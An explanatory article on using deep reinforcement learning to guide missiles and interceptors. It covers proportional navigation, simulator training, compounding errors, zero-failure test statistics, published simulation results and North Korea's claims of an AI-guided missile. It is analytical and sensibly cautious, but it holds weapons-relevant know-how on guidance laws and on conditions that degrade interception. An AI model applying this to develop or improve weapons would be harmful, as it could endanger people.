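# Deep reinforcement learning in missile guidance and its reliability outside the training distribution

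## How learned guidance works and why its test scores depend on the conditions tested

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward. An algorithm then adjusts the network so that it more often takes actions that lead to a high total reward. Researchers have used this method to steer simulated missiles, interceptor drones and fighter aircraft, and some of these systems score close to 100 per cent in tests. These scores apply to the conditions tested, including the speeds, the sensor noise and the target's manoeuvres. Judging how reliable a system is under other conditions requires some knowledge of what the network learns, what it replaces and what a series of tests can prove.

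Deep reinforcement learning can work on real hardware. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone that learned from simulation combined with data from physical flights and won several head-to-head races against each of three human champions. Missile guidance differs from racing on a fixed circuit because the target moves, perhaps in ways that nobody simulated.

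### Homing and proportional navigation

A guided missile can change its path after launch to correct for a gust of wind or an aiming error, which an unguided rocket cannot do. A homing missile does this using data from an onboard sensor called the seeker. In *Guest Editor's Introduction*, an overview from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Palumbo (2010) attributes the accuracy of homing to measurements that steadily improve as the missile approaches its target.

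A missile's filter estimates the target's position and motion from noisy seeker readings. The guidance law is the rule that uses this estimate to decide how the missile should accelerate to meet its target. An autopilot then moves the fins or thrusters to produce that acceleration and keeps the airframe stable. The process repeats with each new seeker reading. A learned network can replace the guidance law alone or several components together.

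The classical guidance law is proportional navigation, and it rests on a fact that sailors use to avoid collisions. Draw a straight line from the missile to the target, the line of sight. If that line keeps the same direction while the distance shrinks, the two will collide, because all the remaining relative motion lies along the line. If the line rotates, the missile is on course to pass in front of the target or behind it. Proportional navigation therefore turns the missile in the direction of the rotation, and harder the faster the line rotates:

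commanded acceleration = N × closing speed × line-of-sight rotation rate

N is a constant without units, usually between 3 and 5. If N is 3, the closing speed is 1,000 metres per second and the line of sight rotates at 0.01 radians per second (a little over half a degree per second), the commanded acceleration is 30 metres per second squared, about three times the acceleration of gravity. As the missile turns, the rotation slows and the commanded acceleration shrinks.

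Proportional navigation takes so little computation that insects can do it. In *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation feedback controller*, Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018) filmed two species of predatory fly and compared their flights with three candidate control rules. Only proportional navigation reproduced the timing and size of the turns. The rule uses the rotation of the line of sight, so the fly doesn't need to estimate the prey's size or distance. The robber fly, which hunts over longer distances against open sky, flew with the rule's adjustable constant, N, at about 3. The killer fly hunts at close quarters, where the line of sight swings very fast, and its N was about 1.5, which may keep it from oversteering. Even a rule with one adjustable number can therefore have a setting that suits one environment better than another.

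Many missiles still use proportional navigation or a close variant. According to Palumbo, engineers had realised by the mid-1970s that highly manoeuvrable targets could make it less effective, and they began to derive new guidance laws by mathematical optimisation. The derivations typically assume noise-free knowledge of the missile's and target's motion, and they simplify how the missile responds to commands. Engineers can tell from the equations the conditions under which a classical law is valid, whereas a learned system's corresponding assumptions are in the simulated flights used to train it and can't be identified by inspecting the network's weights.

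### How a simulator trains a policy

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a textbook-length overview, defines the standard terms. At each time step, a trained network called the policy receives an observation and chooses an action. For a missile, the observation might be the target's direction and how fast that direction is changing, and the action might be an acceleration command. The environment then updates and supplies the next observation. A reward is a single number that scores what happened. An episode is one complete run, which here means one engagement from start to hit or miss.

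Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

value of a policy = average over episodes of (reward at step 1 + reward at step 2 + … + reward at the last step)

For each training engagement, the simulator draws a starting position, a target and a set of disturbances. The current policy flies the engagement, and the algorithm shifts the network's weights slightly towards actions that earned more reward. Engineers write the simulator and the reward rather than writing the guidance law directly, and the law results from many of these updates. This approach is attractive because a simulator can include noise, delays and complicated aerodynamics that a derivation on paper has to leave out.

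The average is over the training distribution, meaning the range of situations met in training and how often each occurred. A situation that occurs in one episode out of 10,000 has very little effect on the average, and one that never occurs has none, so training doesn't directly shape what the policy does in that situation. The network will still output a command, which may be a good one if the situation resembles familiar ones in the ways that matter, but the training score is no evidence of that.

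*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) observes that much of reinforcement learning research evaluated policies in exactly the environment used to train them. This was the usual test for years, and it could not show how a policy would perform under other conditions. Such policies did badly in slightly adjusted versions of the environment, and often failed when only the random seed that set the starting conditions was new. A stricter test draws fresh cases from the same distribution. In Procgen, a suite of computer games, researchers train a policy on 200 generated levels and then score it on the full range of levels that the generator can produce. This detects memorisation, but a policy can pass and still fail on cases from a different distribution, some of which are likely to occur in field use.

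### Three places where conditions can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system meets in training and in use. An input or situation that training covered barely or not at all is out of distribution. A system is brittle if its performance falls sharply after a small change in conditions. For a guided vehicle, the change can come from the sensor, the vehicle and its surroundings, or the opponent.

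Sensor shift changes the readings, for example by adding noise, a constant offset or gaps, while the vehicle and its surroundings behave as before. If the vehicle or its surroundings change instead, the readings stay accurate but the same command produces a different motion, because the air is thinner, the body heavier or an actuator weaker than in the simulator. Benchmarks can test these shifts separately. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) adds noise to the observations or randomly replaces them with zeros in one set of experiments, and alters the dynamics in another. A good result on noisy readings is weak evidence that a policy can handle a weakened actuator.

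Opponent shift means that the target moves differently from the simulated targets. Kirk and colleagues note that one could mathematically treat other players as part of the environment's dynamics, but that researchers tend to use quite different methods for them. In guidance, there is also a practical reason to separate opponents from the rest of the environment, because an opponent, unlike wind, may respond to the interceptor and even search for a policy's weaknesses.

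How far a condition has moved from those in training matters as much as where the change arises. If training covered a range of vehicle weights, a new weight inside that range requires interpolation, and one outside it requires extrapolation. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) tests both on simulated bodies with varying gravity or actuator strength, along with a mixed case in which one quantity lies outside its training range while another stays inside. When a test report gives one figure for "unseen conditions", readers can't tell which of these cases it covers.

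Extrapolation may be possible if designers build known equations of motion into the network or its training. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) calls generalisation from a few training conditions impossible without structure or prior information, but adds that in many control problems engineers know the equations of motion and are unsure only of the numbers in them. This approach seems likely to help more with vehicle shift than with opponent shift, because such equations describe flight but not an opponent's decisions.

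The most common remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics, noise and targets during training so that the policy meets a wider range of conditions. It aims to improve sim-to-real transfer, the degree to which behaviour learned in simulation carries over to a physical vehicle. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) describes the method as treating the differences between simulator and reality as variability within the simulator. If an engineer knows a vehicle's mass only to within 10 per cent, the simulator draws a new mass from that range for every episode. The policy then has to work across the range or, if it has memory, adapt to each episode's mass.

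Real conditions may still fall outside the band. Even after careful calibration, the simulator remains a rough approximation of the physical set-up, according to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021). *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the approach as a hope that a large enough set of training conditions will include the test conditions as one more variation. That hope is reasonable for quantities that engineers have thought of and can bound, but not for effects that the simulator lacks altogether.

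Widening the range of training conditions also has a drawback. In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) found that randomisation can produce policies that perform below their potential and vary widely. They attributed this to sampling all conditions uniformly, and got more consistent policies by training more often on the most informative variations. Performance therefore depends on how often each condition occurs in training, as well as whether it occurs at all.

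### Why a small error can grow

A program that labels photographs can get one wrong without affecting the next. Steering is different, because each action changes the next input.

In missile guidance, a slight early error, too small to matter by itself, can carry a learned policy into a state that training hardly covered. The line of sight rotates at a rate equal to the sideways relative speed divided by the distance. A leftover sideways speed of 10 metres per second therefore rotates it at 0.01 radians per second when the target is a kilometre away, and at 0.1 when it is 100 metres away. With the values used earlier, proportional navigation would command 30 metres per second squared at the first distance and 300 at the second, where a tenth of a second remains. A learned policy that nearly always reached the last 100 metres on a good course during training has little experience of a line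 of sight that rotates so fast at that distance, so its next command may be worse than the last.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies how mistakes can compound in imitation learning, in which a network copies an expert's actions. A network that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits would make an average of Tε mistakes over T steps if its errors had no effect on later inputs. But one mistake can lead to situations the expert never visited, so the expected number can reach T²ε. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent and 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.1 in the first case and could reach 10 in the second.

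The extra cost reaches the worst case of T²ε in some tasks but is smaller in others. Ross and colleagues show that it is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to later costs and ε is measured in the situations that the network itself visits. The value of u stays small if the expert could get back on course within a few steps of a mistake. This is true for much of a homing flight, since each new reading allows a correction, but not near the end, when there is no time left to recover.

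*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves a harsher result for continuous actions such as steering commands. On certain tasks, the error of a learner with a smooth policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In the example used for the proof, the error grows by a factor of 17/16 per step, up to a ceiling. At that rate, a hundred steps multiply it about 430 times. Roboticists sometimes query the policy less often and carry out several actions per query, a practice that *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) links to concern about compounding error. This would be hard for an interceptor pursuing a manoeuvring target, because it would fly on old measurements between queries.

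None of these theorems is about reinforcement learning, which is partly protected from the errors they describe. Ross and colleagues propose training the learner on the situations its own actions bring about, with an expert supplying the correct actions. Reinforcement learning already generates such situations, because the policy flies its own training episodes and encounters the results of its own mistakes. But it makes those mistakes in the simulator. With a biased sensor or a sluggish actuator, the same policy will make different mistakes, which lead to different states, and the protection weakens. Theory does not settle whether feedback then corrects the vehicle's course or the errors accumulate, so the policy has to be tested under each condition.

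### From test score to hit rate in use

The hit rate is the share of engagements that end within the threshold miss distance that a study counts as success. A fragmentation warhead can be effective from some distance away, while an interceptor that relies on direct impact tolerates only a very small miss. The same flights can therefore produce different hit rates, depending on the threshold.

Divide the engagements in actual use into those that resemble the training distribution and those that are novel. Let q be the share of novel ones, s_in the hit rate in familiar conditions and s_out the hit rate in novel ones. Then

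hit rate in use = (1 − q) × s_in + q × s_out

A policy's overall hit rate depends on how often it meets novel conditions, even though its test score stays the same. For example, a hypothetical policy might hit 99 per cent of the time in familiar conditions and 27 per cent in novel ones. If 5 per cent of engagements are novel, its overall hit rate is 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 27 = 95.4 per cent. If 30 per cent are novel, it is 0.70 × 99 + 0.30 × 27 = 77.4 per cent.

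| Share of novel engagements (q) | Hit rate in use | Misses per 1,000 engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 99.0 per cent | 10 |
| 5 per cent | 95.4 per cent | 46 |
| 30 per cent | 77.4 per cent | 226 |

When 5 per cent of engagements are novel, misses are more than four times as frequent as when none are. By the same formula, at q = 30 per cent, raising the policy's performance in novel conditions from 27 to 50 per cent adds 6.9 percentage points to the hit rate in use, whereas raising it in familiar conditions from 99 to 100 per cent adds only 0.7.

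The formula has weaknesses as a forecast. It uses a single average, s_out, for all novel conditions, from a slightly noisier sensor to a kind of target that no one had simulated. Because s_in is also an average, it falls if hard but familiar engagements become more common, even when nothing new has appeared. The term q is the most troublesome because it describes future use. Developers can only estimate it, and an opponent who learns which conditions are novel has good reason to increase it.

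### What a test series without misses proves

Suppose a policy flies n test engagements and misses none. If the engagements are independent and each has a probability p of a miss, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The conventional 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent, which is approximately 3/n. One hundred engagements without a miss are therefore consistent with a miss rate of up to about 3 per cent, and 300 with a rate of up to about 1 per cent.

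Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, apply the same calculation to software that estimates the age of shop customers. At 95 per cent confidence, they need about 60 trials without a failure to support a reliability of 95 per cent, 600 for 99.5 per cent and 1,500 for 99.8 per cent. They treat these numbers as a rule of thumb because the calculation assumes that every trial is equally likely to fail, and real age estimators are more likely to fail on some faces than others. Interception has the same problem, since a target on a straight course is easier to hit than one that turns. Drawing the test engagements at random from a fixed mix avoids this problem, because each draw then has the same overall chance of a miss, but the resulting bound applies only to that mix.

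Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, limit their reliability model for self-driving cars to a stable pattern of use and a fixed set of conditions, such as dry city streets by day at 10 to 15 metres per second with one version of the software. Even a neighbouring speed band counts as a different set of conditions. They add that successive decisions on one journey influence one another, so they are only approximately independent. For a missile, it makes sense to count whole engagements rather than time steps, because the steps within a flight depend heavily on one another. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) states that a failure rate can be treated as constant only if the system is finished and its environment does not change. Retraining the network after the tests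 violates the first of these conditions.

The same arithmetic applies to any subset of the tests. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, recommends the 3/n rule for subgroups of patients and warns that a trial without a given side effect does not show the drug to be free of it. If 20 of the 300 engagements without a miss involved a turning target, the upper bound on the miss rate for turning targets is about 14 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the whole series. If none did, the series sets no bound for turning targets. Readers cannot see this in a report that gives only the total. Similarly, Salako and Muhammad found that when failure records omit the type of failure, even assessors who use them cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

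Simulated runs are cheap, but *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that the number of possible tests is infinite. More runs from the same simulator tighten the bound only for the conditions it generates. The two formulas together give a lower limit on the hit rate in use. After n runs without a miss in familiar conditions, and with nothing known about novel ones, the rate could be as low as (1 − q) × (1 − 3/n). With 3,000 such runs, this limit is 94.9 per cent if 5 per cent of engagements are novel, and 69.9 per cent if 30 per cent are. Ten times as many runs would raise either figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Raising the limit substantially requires tests in the novel conditions or restrictions on use that keep q small.

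## What has been built, in published research and in claimed weapons

Evidence about learned missile guidance comes from published simulations, flight demonstrations and government announcements. A simulation study usually lists its test conditions, so readers can see what its scores cover, but it involves no flights. A flight demonstration tests a policy in real air with real sensors, generally over a small number of flights. Deep reinforcement learning has passed such tests on other vehicles, such as the racing drone Swift, and AI agents have flown the X-62A fighter. A government may announce a genuine missile launch without saying what the software did during it. The research from Cranfield, Beijing and Arizona took place entirely in simulators, while North Korea made a claim about an actual weapon in October 2026.

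### What a network can replace

In a conventional missile, engineers design the guidance law and the autopilot separately. A neural network can replace either or both, and the changes in conditions it faces depend on which it replaces.

A learned guidance law deals mostly with geometry and leaves control of the airframe to a conventional autopilot, which should absorb much of the difference if the air is thinner than expected. A learned autopilot has to handle that kind of change itself. In *Computational Missile Guidance*, He, Shin and Tsourdos mention their earlier work, in which a learned flight controller outperformed model-based ones when the model of the vehicle was uncertain. A network that replaces both the guidance law and the autopilot reads the sensors and moves the fins, with no conventional controller to correct its mistakes.

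Gaudet and Furfaro (2021), in *Integrated and Adaptive Guidance and Control for Endoatmospheric Missiles via Reinforcement Meta-Learning*, explain one reason to want such a network anyway. A missile's response to its fins depends on its altitude and speed, which it can't practically measure in flight. Engineers therefore choose the autopilot's settings from the path they predict, and the settings stay fixed until the end of the flight. If the target's manoeuvres pull the missile onto a very different path, accuracy suffers.

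### A learned guidance law from Cranfield and Beijing

In a 2021 aerospace journal study, He and colleagues at Cranfield University in England and the Beijing Institute of Technology replaced only the guidance law, in two ways. One policy learned the acceleration command from scratch. The other kept a formula of the proportional navigation type and learned only its gain, the constant N.

The simulation was simple, with missile and target as points moving at constant speed in a vertical plane, without aerodynamic forces. During training the target flew straight. In tests without sensor noise, the policy that had learned from scratch missed by less than 2 metres every time. It also intercepted targets that manoeuvred at random, which it had not encountered in training, although its steering oscillated in some of these runs. In two example engagements, He and colleagues compared it with proportional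 navigation, with N set to 3 and to 5. Every version hit the target, and the learned policy used slightly less control effort. The engagements illustrate this difference, but two are too few to establish a hit rate.

Both policies fell from a perfect record when He and colleagues added noise to the readings. Success meant a miss of under 2 metres. The policy trained from scratch succeeded in 61 per cent of engagements against straight-flying targets and 58 per cent against manoeuvring ones, while the policy that learned only the gain managed 78 and 74 per cent. They describe both as strongly robust to noise, which is hard to reconcile with these results, though the noise was very heavy, far heavier than in the Arizona simulations. They didn't test proportional navigation under the same noise, so it is unclear how much of the decline comes from learning and how much would have occurred with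 any guidance law.

Comparing the two learned policies is more informative, because both faced the same noise. The one that kept the classical formula did about 16 percentage points better. He and colleagues had tried keeping it because learning from scratch could fail from some starting positions. The formula already steers towards a collision course, so the network has fewer ways to go wrong, which probably explains much of the gain. They make only modest claims about new conditions, and leave realistic flight models and validation in uncertain environments to future work.

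### How a policy with memory adapts

Researchers at the University of Arizona instead used reinforcement meta-learning, which trains a policy with memory on many variants of a task so that it adapts to the variant it encounters. Gaudet, Linares and Furfaro (2019) explain the method in *Adaptive Guidance and Integrated Navigation with Reinforcement Meta-Learning*, using simulated landings on Mars and on asteroids.

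A lander may be unable to measure its own mass. An engine force of 8,000 newtons accelerates it at 4 metres per second squared if it has a mass of 2,000 kilograms, and at 8 if it has a mass of 1,000. A policy without memory receives only the current position and speed, so it gives the same command in both cases. A policy with memory carries a set of numbers, called the hidden state, from one step to the next and updates them with each reading. A light lander slows more than a heavy one after the same command, so the hidden state changes differently, which leads to different later commands. The network doesn't have to calculate the mass explicitly.

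The network's weights stay frozen during flight, so the policy no longer learns as it did in training. Training has already fixed how each sequence of readings changes the hidden state, and how the hidden state changes the commands. The policy's ability to adapt therefore depends on the variants simulated during training. In the landing study, these included weakened engines, biased position estimates and a lander that burned off most of its mass on the way down.

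Domain randomisation without memory trains on similarly varied conditions, but it produces a policy with a fixed response to each reading. Gaudet and colleagues accept that such a policy is often robust. They object that it can't adjust during the flight, so it has to compromise between the light lander and the heavy one.

### Interception by angles alone

*Reinforcement Learning for Angle-Only Intercept Guidance of Maneuvering Targets*, a second 2019 paper by Gaudet, Furfaro and Linares, applied the method to an interceptor above the atmosphere. Its target was a manoeuvring re-entry vehicle, the part of a ballistic missile that carries the warhead back down. The interceptor had to hit the vehicle directly, defined as a miss of less than 50 centimetres. The policy received the target's direction and how fast that direction was changing, but not its distance, and switched the thrusters on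 and off. The simulation left out gravity and decoys and assumed that the seeker tracked perfectly.

They compared the policy with augmented zero-effort-miss guidance, a classical law. This law calculates how far the missile would miss if it stopped steering now and the target kept its present acceleration, then steers to remove that miss. It received the target's exact position, velocity and acceleration, far more information than the learned policy had.

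| Test conditions | Learned policy, miss under 50 cm | Classical law, miss under 50 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Same ranges as in training | 68 per cent | 45 per cent |
| Largest aiming error and target acceleration used in training | 53 per cent | 28 per cent |
| Aiming error one degree larger still | 49 per cent | 28 per cent |
| A kind of manoeuvre absent from training | 25 per cent | 19 per cent |

Gaudet, Furfaro and Linares conclude that the policy generalises well to new engagements, and part of their evidence supports this. Accuracy didn't change when they widened the ranges of starting distances, speeds and angles, and the extra degree of aiming error lowered it by only 4 points. They also call the standard test engagements novel because their random values had not come up in training. But those values were drawn from the training distribution, so the 68 per cent measures accuracy under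 familiar conditions.

The classical law serves as a control for the unfamiliar manoeuvre. It wasn't trained on any manoeuvre, yet it also did worse, so the new manoeuvre was harder in itself. The manoeuvre also broke the law's assumption that the target's acceleration would stay constant. Compared with the second row of the table, where the target also had its maximum acceleration, the classical law lost 9 points and the learned policy lost 28, although the rows aren't a perfect match because the aiming error was at its maximum in one and random in the other. The learned policy still did better, but it lost most of its lead. With the looser standard of a miss under 1 metre, the lead shrank from 12 points to 1. Much of the learned policy's advantage seems to have been specific to the kind of manoeuvre used in training.

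Gaudet and colleagues expect a policy to generalise well if a new engagement keeps the seeker's angles, and their rates of change, within the ranges met in training. This condition is sensible because someone can check it from the readings, but it is incomplete. A policy with memory also responds to the order of the readings, and familiar values can arrive in an unfamiliar order.

### One network for guidance and autopilot

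Gaudet and Furfaro went further in 2021 and replaced both the guidance law and the autopilot of a simulated air-to-air missile. The simulator was much more detailed, modelling the missile's rotation as well as its path and varying the aerodynamics between engagements. It also included a well-known problem with radar seekers, in which the protective nose cone, or radome, bends incoming signals and makes the target appear slightly out of place. Because this error changes as the missile turns, the missile's own rotation can look like movement of the target, and steering in response causes more rotation.

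They ran 5,000 engagements under each of several conditions. Only the first and last rows of the table use the training conditions.

| Condition | Miss under 1 m | Miss under 3 m |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 91 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Target's maximum acceleration 2.5 times the training limit | 76 per cent | 93 per cent |
| Aerodynamics varied by up to 30 per cent | 79 per cent | 93 per cent |
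| Radome distortion up to twice the training limit | 77 per cent | 98 per cent |
| Radome distortion up to five times the training limit | 46 per cent | 84 per cent |
| Strongest flexing of the missile's body | 88 per cent | 95 per cent |
| As in training, but with a network without memory | 10 per cent | 22 per cent |

Gaudet and Furfaro compared the learned system with proportional navigation using a conventional "three-loop" autopilot, which they call the standard for currently deployed missile systems. Against a target turning steadily at 8 g, the learned system came within 1 metre in 92 per cent of cases and the conventional one in 25 per cent. They describe this as a large margin, which it is at 1 metre, but the conventional system came within 3 metres in 100 per cent of cases and the learned one in 97 per cent. Which system is better therefore depends on how close the warhead has to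 get.

Even these comparisons are loose. The conventional system flew in a simpler simulator, confined to one plane and without drag, and it received its true altitude and speed, which made its task easier, as Gaudet and Furfaro point out. Its percentages also count combinations of altitude and distortion in which the typical miss was under 3 metres, so they can include individual flights that missed by more. The learned system's percentages count single flights. More importantly for reliability, the conventional system was never tested with the doubled or fivefold distortion, so nobody knows whether it would have coped better.

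The researchers also trained a version for infrared seekers, which don't measure distance. It came within 1 metre of the target in 88 per cent of engagements under its training conditions, but it tolerated less noise, so they had to halve the simulated seeker noise to get that result. The 88 per cent is therefore not directly comparable with the earlier 91 per cent.

### Does memory solve the problem?

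Gaudet and Furfaro claim that the memory supports fast adaptation to "novel environments outside of the training distribution". The method doesn't guarantee this, because the ability to adapt is itself learned and can also fail outside the training distribution. Only tests can establish how far it extends.

The test with a flexing body is the best evidence for the claim. The training simulator treated the missile as rigid, yet performance hardly changed when the body began to bend. In the test, bending acted mainly by disturbing the aerodynamic forces, and performance probably held up because the policy had trained with aerodynamic forces that differed from flight to flight. Those training variations stayed fixed within each flight, though, whereas bending varied during it, so the result does show some ability to handle conditions beyond those in training. However, with the strongest flexing,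 4.5 per cent of flights broke one of the limits on load, viewing angle or motion, compared with none under training conditions.

With fivefold radome distortion, performance fell from 91 to 46 per cent despite the policy's memory. Distortion was small in training, so apparent target movement was usually real. A policy that learned this association could mistake the larger distortion for target movement and chase it. Gaudet and Furfaro don't test this explanation, but it fits the result. Memory doesn't help if the policy has learned to attribute a pattern to the wrong cause, and it may make matters worse by carrying the error into later commands.

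The drop from 91 to 10 per cent without memory shows that this combined controller needs memory, but not how much of the benefit comes from adaptation. Gaudet and Furfaro point out that a conventional three-loop autopilot also accumulates past errors, so it too has a simple memory. A network given only current measurements may therefore be unable to do an autopilot's ordinary job, let alone adapt to unusual conditions. Adding altitude and speed to the memoryless network's inputs didn't help, so the lack of history is a more likely cause of the drop than the lack of those two measurements.

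In both missile papers, the Arizona researchers suggest that performance in the hard cases might improve if training included them, using larger distortions in one paper and a mix of manoeuvres in the other. They are probably right, although this approach has the same limit as domain randomisation. In newer Arizona simulations, hit rates vary even more, from 100 down to 27 per cent depending on the conditions.

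Gaudet and Furfaro also expect adaptation to make successful flight tests more likely, and they suggest that a policy might be moved from simulator to missile without further training. Their paper reports no flight tests that could confirm either idea.

### North Korea's claims

On 3 October 2026, North Korea launched a missile from the Wonsan area on its east coast. According to the AFP report *North Korea's Kim oversaw launch of missile that uses AI* (New Vision, 2026), Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, said that AI enabled the missile to change its path at low altitude and that there was "no way to avoid" an attack. South Korea's defence ministry replied that South Korea and the United States were well able to detect and intercept the missile.

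Outsiders confirm the launch. South Korea's military tracked a flight of more than 700 kilometres. Japan's defence ministry reported that the missile fell into the sea outside Japan's exclusive economic zone, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava's *Hiperszonikus rakétával kísérletezett Észak-Korea, a mesterséges intelligenciát is bevetették* (2026). North Korea says the missile hit a target at sea 1,000 kilometres away, according to the same article.

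Kim Yo Jong argued that the difference between the two distances showed South Korea and Japan had failed to track the missile, according to a Bulgarian report, Стандарт's *Ким показа новата ракета пред дъщеря си. Най-любопитната подробност е вътре*. North Korea may instead have overstated the distance. Neither explanation shows whether the missile used AI. A missile that flies low or turns can be hard to track, whatever software controls it.

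A change of course does not indicate a learned policy either. Gaudet and colleagues note that a re-entry vehicle could manoeuvre periodically, without reacting to any sensor. Népszava reports that South Korean officials called the approach not unusual and thought it too early to draw firm conclusions about the weapon's potential.

North Korea also published the coordinates of the impact. Hong Min of the Korea Institute for National Unification told AFP that they were precise to roughly 30 centimetres, which he took as a sign of confidence. That figure is the precision of the published coordinates, not a measured miss distance, and no outside measurement accompanies it. Even if the missile did hit its target, one success in one attempt is consistent with a miss rate of up to 95 per cent, by the calculation used for test series without misses.

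The nature of the AI is unknown. Entrevue's *North Korea Claims AI-Guided Ballistic Missile* notes that the statements gave no technical details and did not indicate where the system originated. As reported, they do not mention reinforcement learning. "AI" could refer to a trained policy, software that recognises terrain or targets, a route planner, or conventional guidance labelled as AI. Hong Sung-pyo, a researcher at the Korean Institute for Military Affairs, considers it too early to say whether the claims match an operational capability.

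North Korea had made a similar claim in May 2026, when it announced what it called its first missile tests with AI guidance. IBTimes UK's *AI Weapons Era Begins in North Korea* reports that outside experts could not confirm how advanced the technology was. Analysts also pointed out that North Korean state media often mix tests of operational weapons with tests of systems still in development.

### Fielded missiles

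None of this evidence confirms that a missile in service uses reinforcement learning. The academic methods were tested only in simulation, and North Korea hasn't identified its method. The most specific statement about deployed weapons in this research is Gaudet and Furfaro's 2021 remark that proportional navigation with a three-loop autopilot was the standard. That remark describes common practice and doesn't rule out exceptions, particularly since governments have good reason to keep guidance software secret.

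To confirm that a missile uses reinforcement learning for guidance, an outsider would need evidence beyond a successful launch that a trained network issued the steering commands and that reinforcement learning produced the network. To judge the network's reliability, they would also need the training conditions and the results of repeated tests, including the misses. Much of this information is public for the simulated missiles, but none of it is for North Korea's missile.

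## A simulated interceptor whose hit rate ranges from 100 to 27 per cent

In 2021, Gaudet and Furfaro found that heavy radome distortion halved the accuracy of their learned missile controller, but they did not test a conventional autopilot under the same distortion. *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (Gaudet, 2026) makes that comparison with a different simulated missile. The missile must strike a fast, manoeuvring target directly, and an engagement counts as a success only if the miss distance is at most 25 centimetres. Each hit rate comes from 5,000 simulated engagements, enough that random variation usually moves it by less than 1.5 percentage points. Chance therefore can't explain most of the differences between controllers.

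### Three controllers under one guidance law

In every version, proportional navigation sets how hard the interceptor should turn, and a controller moves the fins to produce that acceleration. The versions differ only in the controller, so learning replaces part or all of the autopilot but not the guidance law. He and colleagues instead replaced the guidance law and simulated no autopilot.

The conventional controller is a three-loop autopilot. Gaudet worked out its settings in advance for three altitudes, and it interpolates between them in flight. The hybrid is the same autopilot with a learned policy that keeps adjusting the settings in flight. The fully learned controller replaces the autopilot with a policy that has memory, is trained by reinforcement meta-learning, and commands the fins directly.

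Gaudet helped the conventional autopilot by choosing its settings through simulations of thousands of whole engagements and by assuming that it controlled the missile's roll perfectly. The hybrid was also given perfect roll control, but the learned controller had to control roll itself. However, the learned controller trained with aerodynamic forces that differed from the standard model by up to 40 per cent, compared with up to 10 per cent when the other two were tuned and trained. Because the three controllers differed in preparation as well as design, the results can't show how much of the learned controller's lead comes from its design.

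All three controllers had a hit rate of 100 per cent in ideal conditions, with no evasion by the target, no radome distortion and no error in the aerodynamic model. Rounding could hide about two dozen misses in 5,000, but the test couldn't distinguish the controllers, whose hit rates differed by up to 64 percentage points under one of the later conditions.

Gaudet also trained a version of the learned controller without memory. In the same ideal conditions, its hit rate was 6 per cent, and it exceeded the missile's load limit in about a third of engagements. A memoryless network had failed almost as badly in 2021, but in conditions that also called for adaptation, which left the cause of the failure unclear. Here there was hardly anything unusual to adapt to, so the network apparently couldn't do an autopilot's ordinary job. The 6 per cent therefore doesn't measure how well the version with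 memory adapts to new conditions.

### Distortion of the seeker's view

Radome distortion makes the target appear to move when the missile turns. Gaudet increased this distortion in steps in simulations with a manoeuvring target and slightly uncertain aerodynamics.

| Radome distortion | Conventional | Hybrid | Fully learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 70 per cent | 80 per cent | 95 per cent |
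| Twice nominal | 60 per cent | 70 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Four times nominal | 35 per cent | 45 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Ten times nominal | 11 per cent | 15 per cent | 27 per cent |

The learned controller had a higher hit rate than the conventional autopilot at every level. Over the tenfold increase, it lost more percentage points (68 against 59) but kept a larger share of its original hits (28 per cent against 16 per cent). Which controller looks more robust therefore depends on whether the decline is measured in percentage points or as a share of the original hit rate.

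Part of the decline in performance arises before any controller acts, because the guidance law responds to the apparent movement as if it were real and commands a turn. All three controllers receive these faulty commands, which probably explains why they deteriorate together. The 27 per cent hit rate therefore describes the whole simulated missile, including its conventional guidance law, not just the network.

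A tenfold increase isn't a small change either, so the fall from 95 to 27 per cent doesn't by itself show that the learned controller is brittle. Doubling the distortion lowered the hit rate by only 5 points. Gaudet gives a nominal level of distortion but doesn't state whether training varied it. The settings above nominal may well be outside the training distribution, but the paper doesn't establish this.

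### Inside and outside the training range

For most of the other tests, the paper lists the training ranges, and readers can check which conditions the learned controller had met.

| Condition | Learned controller's training | Conventional | Hybrid | Fully learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training mix of manoeuvres | Inside | 70 per cent | 80 per cent | 95 per cent |
| One weaving rhythm | At the edge | 50 per cent | 45 per cent | 63 per cent |
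| Aerodynamics off by up to 40 per cent | Almost entirely inside | 60 per cent | 70 per cent | 84 per cent |
| Target's maximum acceleration doubled | Outside | 52 per cent | 53 per cent | 83 per cent |
| Altered starting conditions | Partly outside | 73 per cent | 83 per cent | 92 per cent |
| Altered start, weave with a changing rhythm | Outside | 58 per cent | 54 per cent | 92 per cent |
| Altered start, weave with abrupt reversals | Outside | 42 per cent | 47 per cent | 70 per cent |

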